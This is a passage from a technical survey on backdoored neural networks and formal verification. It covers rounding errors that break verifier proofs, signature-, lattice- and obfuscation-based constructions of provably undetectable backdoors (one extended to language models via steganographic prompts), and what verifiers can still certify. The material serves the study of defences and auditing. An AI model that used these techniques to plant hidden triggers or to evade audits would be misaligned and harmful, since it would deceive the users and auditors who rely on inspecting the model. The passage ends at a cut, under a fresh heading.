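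The danger seems limited. Szász and colleagues say that their backdoors are "quite obvious to detect" for anyone who inspects the weights, and that their aim was theoretical. The attacker must also know something about the environment where the victim will run the network. One of the two networks that every verifier missed did not misbehave in any of the eight environments the researchers tried. They argue that a sound verifier should have caught it anyway, since users can rarely list every order of operations their software might use.

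### How much does rounding matter for ordinary networks?

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured the gap between proof and deployed program with a verifier that computes in exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness, so the verifier's own rounding could not cause any mismatch. The verifier bounds how fast a network's scores can change, and certifies an image if the winning label leads by more than the scores could change within a distance $\varepsilon$. On three ordinarily trained networks running in single precision, Murray found certified inputs with counterexamples, but only for $\varepsilon$ between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At commonly used distances, such as 0.3 for digits, a search found no counterexample to any certified test image.

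Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors larger. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the verifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, the search now found a counterexample within the certified distance. For a classifier of small photographs, it found counterexamples for 370 images, or 7.9% of those certified. The true counts may be higher, since the search can miss counterexamples.

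These results are reassuring for someone who trained the network honestly and wants to know how robust it is, but much less so for someone worried about backdoors, who has to assume that the supplier chose the weights to deceive. The problem affects only proofs, because the user can test any trigger a solver finds by running it on the deployed program.

Even the verification competition has had to choose one program as its reference. Earlier editions allowed small violations of a problem's constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers ran every counterexample through one fixed version of one software library. A counterexample that met the output condition only to within $10^{-4}$ still earned full points, but the organizers did not use it to reject another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge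 that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the software.

### Extending the proof to the program

One remedy is to add a safety margin for rounding. A textbook result says that when a program adds $n$ numbers, the error is at most about

$$(n-1)\,u \sum_i |x_i|,$$

whatever the order, where $u$ is the largest relative error of a single operation. For the three numbers in the opening example, with $u = 2^{-53}$ (the value when the machine rounds to the nearest number), this comes to about 4. The bound therefore says that the program's result lies within 4 of the true value, 1. That covers both 0 and 1, though very loosely.

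Murray combines errors of this sort layer by layer to bound how far rounding can move the scores for any input in the region. The winning label's lead must then exceed this bound as well as the change that the real-number analysis allows. The new check takes milliseconds per image and rejected every certificate for which the search had found a counterexample. It rejected few certificates on most of the networks but more on the photograph classifier, where measuring the network's rounding errors in double precision before deployment recovered most of them. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks when the networks ran in single precision. Murray's method assumes standard rounding and networks of fully connected layers.

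The same idea would work for triggers. If rounding can change the difference between two scores by at most $\beta$, the solver can look for a patch $t$ that satisfies

$$f_y\big(x_i[I \mapsto t]\big) > f_k\big(x_i[I \mapsto t]\big) - \beta \quad\text{for all } i \text{ and all } k \ne y.$$

Any patch that works on all the sample images in the deployed network also satisfies this weaker condition. If the solver proves that no patch satisfies it, the deployed network has no such trigger. If a network's weights produce large rounding errors, $\beta$ would be large and the proof would probably fail, which is the right outcome for a suspicious network.

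Another option is to use fixed-point arithmetic, where every number is a multiple of the same small unit, such as $2^{-16}$. The sum of two multiples is another multiple, so addition is exact and can be done in any order, as long as no result exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Only multiplication needs rounding, and the rounding error has a known maximum. Szász and colleagues mention this as a way to make practically sound verification possible. However, the user has to run the network in fixed point, and the verifier has to prove that nothing overflows.

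A user who wants to keep floating point can instead fix the order of operations and verify that order. If a verifier follows the program's order at the same precision, its intervals will contain the program's output. For $(2^{53} + 1) - 2^{53}$, outward rounding gives bounds of $2^{53}$ and $2^{53} + 2$ after the first step, and of 0 and 2 after the second, which include the program's answer of 0. But forcing a program to use one order makes it slower, and *TAO* notes that it also takes considerable engineering. The proof would also no longer apply if a change of library, graphics card or batch size altered the order. If the order is unknown, the verifier needs to find the worst one. Szász and colleagues show that sorting the numbers by size does not always find it, and they suspect that the general problem is NP-hard.

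### Is finite precision harder to verify?

In theory, verifying a finite-precision network is not much harder than verifying a real-number one. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that deciding whether a finite-precision network has a counterexample is NP-complete when linear constraints describe the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs. The problem is also NP-complete for real-number networks. Allowing any order of addition keeps the finite-precision problem in NP, since the certificate can state the order along with the counterexample.

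The problem can become harder if the constraints refer to individual bits and the number of bits is part of the question. The number one million takes only a few symbols to write, but an input can then have a million bits, so a counterexample may be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. Alsmann and colleagues show that for fixed point this version is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. PSPACE contains the whole polynomial hierarchy, including the class of Wurm's trigger problem. For general floating point the problem is at least as hard, and its exact difficulty is unknown. For a user with a finished network in a standard format, the number of bits is fixed, and the problem stays NP-complete even with constraints on individual bits.

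Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for finite precision are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead". That is true of the complexity class, but it implies little about running times. Real-number solvers rely on the network being linear once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. Rounding makes the output of almost every operation change in tiny steps, so the deployed network is not linear even with the ReLUs fixed.

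The most literal approach is to give the network's program code to general software verifiers that model floating point bit by bit. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports results for eight such tools on 912 problems. None correctly proved more than 76 properties. ESBMC, which proved 76, gave no wrong answers in that run but ran out of time on 539 problems and out of memory on another 211.

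## How can a backdoor be provably undetectable?

Network size and rounding errors can make a backdoor hard to find, but a supplier can also design one so that finding it would require breaking a cryptographic system. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) precisely defined such backdoors and proved that they exist if certain well-studied problems are hard for computers.

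In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a small change to their application that guarantees approval. The change might be in the last digits of the amount they ask for. The bank can test the classifier on past applications for as long as it likes, and may be able to read every weight.

### A guessing game

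The definition uses three algorithms. Train is the honest training algorithm. It draws labeled examples from some source of data and returns a classifier $h$, whose two labels are $-1$ and $1$. Backdoor is the attacker's version. It draws on the same data and returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a secret string $bk$, the backdoor key. Activate takes an input $x$ and the key, and returns a slightly altered input $x'$ with

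$$\|x' - x\| \le \gamma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

Activate must succeed on every input in some set, ideally the set of all inputs. The trigger is the change Activate makes to an input, and it can be fixed or input-specific.

So far nothing requires the backdoor to be hidden. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, state that requirement as a game. A challenger tosses a fair coin $b$. If $b = 0$, the challenger gives the tester an honest network, and if $b = 1$, a backdoored one without its key. The tester $A$ then outputs a guess $b'$. Its advantage is

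$$\big|\,2\Pr[b' = b] - 1\,\big| \;=\; \big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big|.$$

A tester that guesses at random has an advantage of 0, one that is right 60% of the time has 0.2, and one that is always right has 1. The two expressions are equal because the coin is fair.

Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor computationally undetectable if every polynomial-time tester has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, for every constant $c$, it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ as the security parameter $n$ (roughly the length of the key) grows. A black-box tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while a white-box tester receives the complete network, with all its weights and wiring.

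In the game, the tester sees one network and has to say whether the honest process or the backdoored one produced it, so a claim that a backdoor is undetectable depends on what counts as the honest process. If the honest process produces accurate networks, the backdoored one must too, since otherwise the tester could measure accuracy. The same goes for any other property that an efficient algorithm can check. If Train produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor would produce a classifier that no efficient algorithm could distinguish from them, even though every input to it had an adversarial example.

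### A signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a password check that runs alongside the original network. The check divides the input's coordinates into $n$ groups and computes one bit for each group, recording whether the number of non-negative coordinates is odd or even. The attacker picks a secret $n$-bit string $v$. When an input's bits match $v$, the new network outputs the sign of one reserved coordinate. Otherwise, it outputs whatever the original network would. To activate the backdoor, the attacker flips the sign of at most one coordinate in each group and sets the reserved coordinate, which takes at most $n + 1$ changes.

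Each query tries only one value of $v$, so a black-box tester that makes $q$ queries finds the right one with probability at most $q/2^n$. For $n = 100$ and a billion queries, that is less than one in $10^{21}$. But anyone who can read the weights can read $v$, and so can anyone who sees a single triggered input, because its bits contain $v$.

A digital signature fixes the second problem. The signer holds a secret signing key and publishes a verification key. The signer can use the signing key to compute a signature $\sigma$ for any message, and anyone can check it with the verification key. No efficient algorithm can produce a new valid signature without the signing key, even after seeing signatures on many messages of its choice. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

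The attacker now treats the input as a string of bits in three parts: $w$, which is most of the input, one bit $y$ for the desired answer, and $n$ bits $\sigma$ where a signature can go. The backdoored classifier is

$$\tilde h(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y),\\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is the signing key. Activate chooses $y$, signs $(w, y)$ and writes the signature into its slot, changing at most $n + 1$ bits. The signature depends on $w$, so the trigger is specific to each input.

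To detect the backdoor, a black-box tester must submit an input with a valid signature, because $h$ and $\tilde h$ give the same answer on every other input. If a tester did so with more than negligible probability, anyone could use it to forge signatures by building $\tilde h$ from the public verification key, running the tester on it, checking each query, and keeping the first one with a valid signature. Forging is infeasible, so a black-box tester can't detect the backdoor. The argument doesn't depend on how the network was trained or what it computes, so the theorem covers every training procedure.

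Even a white-box tester can't find an input on which the two classifiers differ, because reading the verification key doesn't help anyone sign. But the tester may well notice that the network contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this. They show that for some signature schemes the check fits into about four layers, so it need not add depth to a deep network, but they do not prove that it is hard to tell apart from the rest of the network. A user who had fixed the network's design in advance, as in the scenario of Gu and colleagues, would see the extra wiring immediately.

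The construction is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. A bank clerk who had collected a thousand doctored applications still could not doctor another, since that would require a new signature. The formal definition compares attackers who have seen triggered inputs with attackers who have not, because the classifier may also have ordinary adversarial examples that either could find.

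### Tampering only with the random numbers

To fool a white-box tester, the weights themselves must look honest. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for a particular training method, random Fourier features, which Rahimi and Recht introduced in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer, whose units compute cosines:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\Big).$$

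Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The training algorithm draws every coordinate of each vector $g_i$ from a standard Gaussian distribution and each $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. It then trains only the output weights $w_i$.

The attacker runs the same algorithm on the same data and changes only the way it draws the vectors $g_i$. The attacker first picks a secret vector $bk$, then draws each $g_i$ so that $\langle g_i, bk\rangle$ is extremely close to $k_i + \tfrac12$ for some whole number $k_i$. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $bk$ to the input. This shifts the angle in each unit by an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses the sign of its cosine:

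$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x + bk\rangle + b_i)\big) \approx \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i) + (2k_i + 1)\pi\big) = -\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big).$$

For example, let the key be $(1, 1)$ and take two units with $g_1 = (0.3, 1.2)$, $g_2 = (-0.9, 0.4)$ and $b_1 = b_2 = 0$. Their dot products with the key are $1.5$ and $-0.5$. On the input $(0.5, 0.25)$, the two cosines are about $-0.951$ and $-0.588$. Adding the key changes the input to $(1.5, 1.25)$ and the cosines to about $0.951$ and $0.588$. Because both cosines change sign, their weighted sum and the label also flip, whatever the output weights are.

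In the real construction, the products are only approximately half-integers, so the new sum is not exactly the negative of the old one. If the old sum was almost zero, the new one might not have the opposite sign. The theorem therefore assumes that the trained output layer keeps every input at least a small distance from the decision boundary, and it does not cover inputs that are closer.

Anyone who knows the key can recognize backdoored weights by computing $\langle g_i, bk\rangle$ for every unit. These numbers cluster around half-integers if the weights are backdoored and spread out smoothly if they aren't. The backdoored weight vectors lie in thin parallel layers, which cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". In most other directions the vectors look like ordinary Gaussian noise, so a tester who doesn't know the key has to find the one direction that reveals the layers.

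The difficulty of finding it comes from a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs $(y, z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian vector and $z$ is a number between 0 and 1. In one version $z$ is uniformly random. In the other,

$$z = \gamma\langle y, s\rangle + e \pmod 1,$$

where $s$ is a secret direction, $\gamma$ is a known scale and $e$ is a small Gaussian error. The task is to tell which version the pairs come from. If we keep only the pairs with $z$ close to $\tfrac12$, the remaining vectors $y$ are pancakes, and $\gamma s$ can serve as the backdoor key. Goldwasser and colleagues then scatter the pancake coordinates among a much larger number of ordinary Gaussian ones, so that the key changes only a few coordinates. With 10,000 coordinates, for example, one choice of parameters gives a key that changes 100 of them and has length 20.

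The proof of undetectability turns a backdoor detector into a test that distinguishes Gaussian vectors from pancake vectors. Given a set of vectors that could be either kind, we use them as the $g_i$, carry out the rest of the training honestly, and pass the network to the detector. The network is exactly what Train would have produced if the vectors are Gaussian, and exactly what Backdoor would have produced if they are pancake vectors. So whenever the detector classifies the network correctly, it also identifies the kind of vectors correctly. This works even if the detector is also given the training data and the random numbers.

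Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that solving CLWE efficiently would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for standard lattice problems. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, and one standard problem is to estimate the length of its shortest nonzero vector. Researchers believe that even quantum computers cannot do this efficiently for every lattice, and they have built much of post-quantum cryptography on related assumptions.

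Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy because its key, $bk$, is a fixed trigger. Anyone with an original input and its triggered version can subtract the first from the second to get $bk$, which then works on any other input.

The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of cosine units and random, untrained hidden weights. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for one hidden layer of random ReLUs, where the trigger increases the variance of the values entering the ReLUs. They call the white-box results a proof of concept. They do not claim that this method can hide a backdoor in a deep network whose layers are all trained by gradient descent, and they leave open whether these backdoors could be made to survive further training.

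Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also criticize the cosine construction because someone without the key can efficiently find better adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit this observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The formula for the hidden units suggests why it holds. The coordinates of each $g_i$ have a standard deviation of 1, so raising a single coordinate of the input by 1 shifts the angle in each unit by a random amount, typically a large part of a full turn, which scrambles the whole hidden layer. Someone without the key who tries this on one coordinate after another should soon find a change of length 1 that flips the label, whereas the key changes many coordinates and has a length of at least 2.

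The undetectability theorem still holds despite this criticism, since it shows only that backdoored networks look like honest ones. But the honest networks are so fragile that the key gives its holder no special power. Goldwasser and colleagues had expected the opposite, arguing that natural adversarial examples need much larger changes than the backdoor does. They also cited evidence that networks with random hidden layers resist attack.

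### Hiding a backdoor by obfuscation

The signature backdoor works in any network but is visible in the weights. An attacker could try to hide the signature check by obfuscating the network, which means rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is hard to understand. Cryptographers have a precise version of this called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated forms apart.

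Goldwasser and colleagues judged this guarantee too weak to give white-box undetectability, because a backdoored network and an honest one compute different functions, giving different outputs on triggered inputs. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) describes a way around this problem. It assumes that honest suppliers obfuscate their networks too, for example to protect trade secrets or private training data. The honest process trains a network, converts it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. The attacker does the same but adds a backdoor to the circuit before obfuscating it.

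The backdoor uses a pseudorandom generator $G$, which stretches a random seed of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from truly random ones. The attacker picks a secret seed $s^*$ and stores $r = G(s^*)$ in the circuit. The circuit reads some of the input's least significant bits as a seed $u$ and others as a signature. If $G(u) = r$ and the signature on the rest of the input is valid, the circuit gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise, it gives the honest output.

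Suppose $r$ were a truly random string. The generator has at most $2^\lambda$ outputs, but there are $2^{2\lambda}$ strings of that length, so with probability at least $1 - 2^{-\lambda}$ no seed gives $r$. The backdoor could then never activate, and the circuit would compute exactly the honest function. Obfuscation would make it indistinguishable from the honest circuit (padded to the same size). Now replace the random $r$ with $G(s^*)$. A tester that noticed the difference could distinguish the generator's output from random bits, which is infeasible. The honest circuit is therefore indistinguishable from one whose backdoor can never activate, which is indistinguishable from one whose backdoor works.

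Kalavasis and colleagues also explain why an attacker can't simply hide a hard logic puzzle in the circuit and use its solution to activate the backdoor. Researchers generally believe that no efficient algorithm solves all such puzzles, but a particular puzzle may still be easy for some algorithm, if only because the algorithm has the answer built in. An attacker needs a way to generate puzzles that every efficient algorithm fails on, and nobody knows whether logic formulas provide one. Wurm's theorem about fixed triggers has the same limitation. It shows that some networks are hard to check, but it doesn't give an attacker a way to produce such networks together with their triggers.

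The resulting backdoor is white-box undetectable and non-replicable, and a supplier can insert it into any network they obfuscate. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the idea to language models. Text has no least significant bits to carry the activating message, so they use steganography to hide it in an ordinary-looking prompt.

The undetectability of these backdoors depends largely on the assumption that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this makes even the honest networks contrived, because they must contain obfuscated circuits, and that known methods of obfuscation are far too inefficient to be practical. Kalavasis and colleagues call their own constructions purely theoretical. If a supplier delivered an obfuscated network today, when nobody else does, the obfuscation itself would be suspicious.

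### Pretrained image classifiers

Choudhary and colleagues wanted a theorem about the kind of network that people download. They start with an ordinary pretrained image classifier, such as a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and change only its final layers, which are fully connected. Let $w$ be the list of weights leading into one unit of such a layer. For some of the units, the attacker replaces $w$ with

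$$\tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s.$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every coordinate, $\xi$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$, and $s$ is a secret direction with few nonzero coordinates, about $\sqrt d$ out of $d$ in the experiments. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24/255. The attacker optimizes it so that adding it to an image shifts the values entering the final layers along $s$. The altered weights amplify this shift and pass it from layer to layer until it raises the score of the target label.

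The backdoor in the random ReLU construction of 2022 is hard to detect because of Sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a set of vectors is plain Gaussian noise or has slightly more variance along one secret direction with few nonzero coordinates. No known algorithm solves this in polynomial time when the extra variance is small enough. Even a tester that knows the original weights $w$ can only subtract them and divide by $\tau$, which leaves exactly this problem, with extra variance $\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

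The guarantee is weaker than the earlier ones. A tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, but at an unspecified rate, and the guarantee covers only a fixed number of altered layers. Choudhary and colleagues explain that a negligible advantage cannot be achieved here because some algorithms for Sparse PCA take less than exponential time.

The honest process is also unusual because it adds noise $\eta$ to a finished network. The theorem compares the backdoored network with this noisy network, not with the original. Choudhary and colleagues argue that this makes no difference, because the noisy network gives the same labels as the original, so any correct detector must pass it as clean. In their experiments, the noisy and original networks agreed on 97.2% to nearly 100% of images. But a user can still reject noisy weights, and the theorem does not rule out a test that recognizes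 the noise. Such a test would catch the backdoored network and rarely reject an honest supplier's network, because honest suppliers don't normally add noise.

Across nine combinations of network and dataset, the backdoor lowered average accuracy by 0.2 to 9.1 percentage points, while the noise alone lowered it by at most 0.2. The theorem allows the tester to know the original network, and such a tester may be able to detect the backdoor in several of these cases just by measuring accuracy. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns layers that grow without limit, but it limits what the theorem implies about networks of the sizes tested. A user who has never seen the original would not know what accuracy to expect. The triggers' average success rate ranged from 61% to nearly 100%, and three published detectors, including Neural Cleanse, had a mean advantage of only 0.12.

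### Testers with unlimited time

All of these theorems assume that the tester has limited computing time. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a result without that assumption, for a different kind of backdoor. They measure how well it is hidden by the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored networks,

$$d_{TV} = \tfrac12 \int |p(A) - q(A)|\, dA,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities of the weights $A$ under the two processes. No tester can have an advantage greater than this distance, however long it runs. If the distance tends to zero as the network grows, the backdoor is statistically undetectable.

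The theorem puts three constraints on the network. Its first layer must multiply the input by an $m \times n$ matrix $A$ of independent Gaussian numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, and training must leave this matrix unchanged. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel levels. The rest of the network, $g$, must be bi-Lipschitz, which means that it neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much:

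$$\alpha\|u - v\| \le \|g(u) - g(v)\| \le \beta\|u - v\|, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

This last constraint excludes the ReLU networks in the earlier sections, because a ReLU maps all negative numbers to zero. Bogdanov and colleagues instead use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small constant. The constraint also excludes most classifiers, since reducing many values to ten label scores maps some points that are far apart to the same output. Their theorem suits networks that produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that other programs compare to judge whether two inputs are similar.

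To plant the backdoor, the attacker picks a random vector $z$ whose $n$ coordinates are all $+1$ or $-1$. The attacker then draws each row $a$ of the matrix from the Gaussian distribution, but only among rows with

$$|\langle a, z\rangle| \le \kappa\sqrt n, \qquad \kappa \approx 2^{-n/m}.$$

For an ordinary Gaussian row, $\langle a, z\rangle$ is typically about as large as $\sqrt n$. Here it is almost zero for every row, so $Az \approx 0$. The whole network $F(x) = g(Ax)$ then satisfies

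$$F(x + z) = g(Ax + Az) \approx g(Ax) = F(x).$$

The holder of $z$ can therefore change every coordinate of any input while the output stays almost the same. The backdoors described so far instead flip a label with a small change to the input. This backdoor could make two different inputs look identical to a system that compares embeddings, but it does not cause images to be classified as a target label.

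This backdoor can be hidden so well because honest networks have the same weakness. There are $2^n$ vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s, and each satisfies all $m$ conditions with probability about $(0.8\kappa)^m$. When $\kappa$ is a little above $2^{-n/m}$, an honest Gaussian matrix will usually have some vectors that satisfy them all, though nobody knows how to find them efficiently. The attacker chooses a vector first, then builds the matrix so that this vector satisfies the conditions.

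The two kinds of matrix still differ slightly. Let $N(A)$ be the number of vectors that work for $A$. A matrix with twice as many of them is twice as likely to come out of the attacker's procedure, relative to its honest probability, so

$$d_{TV} = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\left|\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]} - 1\right|,$$

with both averages taken over honest matrices. Most of the proof goes into showing that $N(A)$ rarely strays far from its average. The resulting distance is at most of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, apart from logarithmic factors. With a million input values and $m = 1{,}000$, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.03.

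Bogdanov and colleagues also show that this bound is nearly the best possible, using a test that anyone can run by adding up the squares of all the entries of $A$. A backdoored row has almost no component in the direction of $z$, so its squares add up to about $n - 1$ on average, instead of $n$. Over the whole matrix, the total is lower by about $m$, compared with a random variation of about $\sqrt{2mn}$. The test therefore has an advantage of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. A user with a single network learns very little from the test, but if a supplier planted a fresh backdoor in each of many thousands of such networks, an auditor could detect the pattern by averaging.

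Hiding the backdoor requires no assumption about hard problems, but keeping its power exclusive does. Bogdanov and colleagues measure this power by comparing the smallest difference in output that an efficient outsider can achieve between two distinct inputs with the difference that the key holder can achieve. If standard lattice problems are hard, the ratio is at least of order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt n\; m^{1/2 + \varepsilon}}$$

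for any $\varepsilon > 0$. It grows exponentially in $n/m$, so the key holder can do far better than any efficient outsider. An outsider with unlimited time could find a suitable $z$ by trying every possibility. But the same search would usually succeed on an honest network too, so finding one would not show that the supplier had planted it.

Their demonstrations fall outside the range where the theorem is informative. They trained an embedding network on small grayscale images of clothing, with $n = 784$ and $m = 256$. This makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ 0.57 and $2^{n/m}$ only about 8, so the theorem guarantees neither good hiding nor much power. They leave the actual distance at such sizes to future work. In a separate experiment on a single matrix with $n = 100$ and $m = 10$, the planted vector gave an output of length $1.6 \times 10^{-10}$, while the best of three search algorithms got no lower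 than 0.03. The key holder's advantage is a factor of more than a hundred million, far above the theorem's $2^{10}$ or so, but getting it required making $\kappa$ so small that the proof of statistical closeness no longer applies. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient tests would still fail, but they have not proved it.

The table compares the six constructions.

| Backdoor | Tester's access | What must be hard or exist | Networks covered | What the attacker changes |
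|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Black-box | One-way functions | Any | Adds a circuit that checks signatures |
| Random Fourier features (2022) | White-box | Lattice problems, through CLWE | One hidden layer of random cosine units | Random numbers for the hidden weights |
| Random ReLUs (2022) | White-box | Sparse PCA | One hidden layer of random ReLUs | Random numbers for the hidden weights |
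| Obfuscation (2024) | White-box | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions | Any, if honest suppliers also obfuscate | The circuit, before obfuscation |
| Pretrained classifiers (2026) | White-box | Sparse PCA | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers, compared with noisy copies | Weights of the final layers |
| Colliding inputs (2026) | White-box, unlimited time | Nothing for hiding; lattice problems for exclusive power | Frozen Gaussian first layer, then bi-Lipschitz layers; whole-number inputs | Random numbers for the first layer |

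## What do the undetectability theorems leave possible?

The undetectability theorems limit what a tester can learn about how a supplier made a network. An exact verifier instead checks whether the finished network has a stated property. If a solver proves that no change of size $\gamma$ or less alters the label of an image $x$, then nobody can flip that label with such a change, even with a backdoor key. This holds whether the supplier poisoned the data, added a signature check or tampered with the random numbers. The proof covers only $x$ and changes no larger than $\gamma$, and it applies to the deployed network only if the solver allowed for rounding.

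### Proofs that a backdoor makes impossible

In a network with the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the holder of the signing key can flip the classification of any input by changing at most $n+1$ of its bits. The network is therefore not robust to changes of that size at any input, so a sound verifier will never prove that it is, and a complete verifier would eventually return a counterexample. Suppose the original classifier was robust at an unsigned input $x$. The original and backdoored classifiers agree on every input without a valid signature, so the counterexample at $x$ must contain one, and the verifier would have to forge a signature to find it.

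A user could also run the solver on each input as it arrives. If the solver proves that the label is the same everywhere within $\gamma$ of an input $x'$, and an attacker made $x'$ from $x$ with a change of size $\gamma$ or less, then $x$ has the same label and the tampering did not affect the result. Inputs that fail the check could go to a person. With the signature backdoor, though, every input fails, because every input has a signed neighbor with the opposite label. The check would protect the bank from doctored loan applications, but the bank would have to process every application by hand.

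Robustness is the wrong property for the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, whose key changes every coordinate of an input while the output stays almost the same. A perfectly robust network could still contain it. A solver would have to check instead that different inputs never have nearly equal outputs:

$$\forall x \ne x' :\quad \|F(x) - F(x')\| > \delta.$$

### Why an efficient verifier would be a detector

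The guessing game from the previous section shows what undetectability means for a verifier that always stops in polynomial time. Treat the verifier as a tester $A$ that outputs 1 when it proves robustness at some chosen input, and let $p$ be the probability that it does so for an honest network. If the backdoor's triggers lie within the region and work on every input, the property is false for every backdoored network, so a sound verifier never proves it for one. The verifier's advantage is then

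$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\big| = |0 - p| = p.$$

If the backdoor is white-box undetectable, $p$ must be negligible. A sound and efficient verifier can therefore prove robustness for almost none of the honest networks, even at a single input and even if every honest network is perfectly robust. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. They add that the argument would also apply to future training methods, as long as someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in the networks they produce.

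How much this matters in practice depends on the construction. In the networks with random cosine units, small input changes produce adversarial examples even without a backdoor, so there is little robustness for a verifier to prove. The argument is stronger for obfuscated networks, because a supplier can obfuscate a network that is robust, and no efficient verifier could then confirm its robustness.

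The signature backdoor without obfuscation is undetectable only to black-box testers, but a verifier reads the weights. An efficient verifier may therefore prove the honest network robust and answer "unknown" on the backdoored one, without finding a trigger. Many honest networks also get "unknown", so the user couldn't treat that answer as evidence of a backdoor, but could refuse to deploy any network without a proof of robustness.

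The same argument can help the user. Suppose a solver with a fixed time limit proves a certain image robust for 95% of the networks that some training method produces. The solver then has an advantage of 0.95 against any backdoor whose triggers fit inside the region and work on that image. Small triggers are therefore hard to hide in networks that are easy to verify. For example, no backdoor key that changes each pixel by at most 0.1 could make the network misclassify the digits that Tjeng and colleagues proved robust. A patch that turns a few pixels from black to white changes them by more than 0.1, so those proofs don't cover it.

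### What exponential time buys

Computational undetectability limits only testers that run in polynomial time, while a complete verifier can take exponential time. No theorem rules out such a verifier eventually finding the trigger, but cryptographers choose keys long enough to make the search impractical. The best known attack on a signature scheme with 128-bit security takes about $2^{128}$ steps, or $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. If a solver had to go through that many cases, a million machines each settling a billion cases per second would take about $10^{16}$ years, nearly 800,000 times the age of the universe. The same machines would take about a millisecond for a 40-bit secret. Each extra bit doubles the solver's work but adds very little to the attacker's.

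Ordinary verification problems can also have $2^{128}$ combinations of cases, since 128 undecided ReLUs are enough. Solvers finish many of these problems because a single bound can eliminate a huge number of combinations. A solver whose bounds did the same for a signature check would be a new way of forging signatures, which cryptographers have looked for without success in the schemes they still trust. Their failure is the only evidence for the $2^{128}$ figure, since nobody has proved that forgery takes that long.

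If the solver did finish, its counterexample would give the user definite information. For the signature backdoor, it would contain a valid signature. For the cosine networks, it could reveal the key, which would expose the pattern in the hidden weights. With enough hidden units, an honest network would almost never show that pattern for any key.

### When honest networks have the same weak points

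Under statistical undetectability, a solver with unlimited time could find a weak point but could not tell whether anyone had planted it. In Bogdanov and colleagues' construction, the weak points are the vectors of $+1$s and $-1$s that the first-layer matrix maps close to zero, and a parameter $\kappa$ sets how close the products must be. With $m = 100$ rows and $\kappa$ equal to twice $2^{-n/m}$, an honest matrix has about $1.6^{100}$ of these vectors on average, or more than $10^{20}$. A backdoored matrix has a similar number, including the planted vector and its negative, and a solver that listed them all could not pick out the planted one.

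The bound on the tester's advantage leads to the same conclusion. In the earlier example, the bound was about 0.03, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a tester with unlimited time who started from even odds would guess right about 51.5% of the time at best. Proving that no such vectors exist is usually impossible too, because even honest networks have them.

However, if standard lattice problems are hard, nobody could have found a vector of this kind efficiently from the finished weights, so a supplier who can produce one almost certainly planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using such a vector to prove who trained a network. The trainer reveals the vector $z$, and anyone can then check whether the network gives nearly the same output on $z$ as on all zeros.

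### Patches that are different for every input

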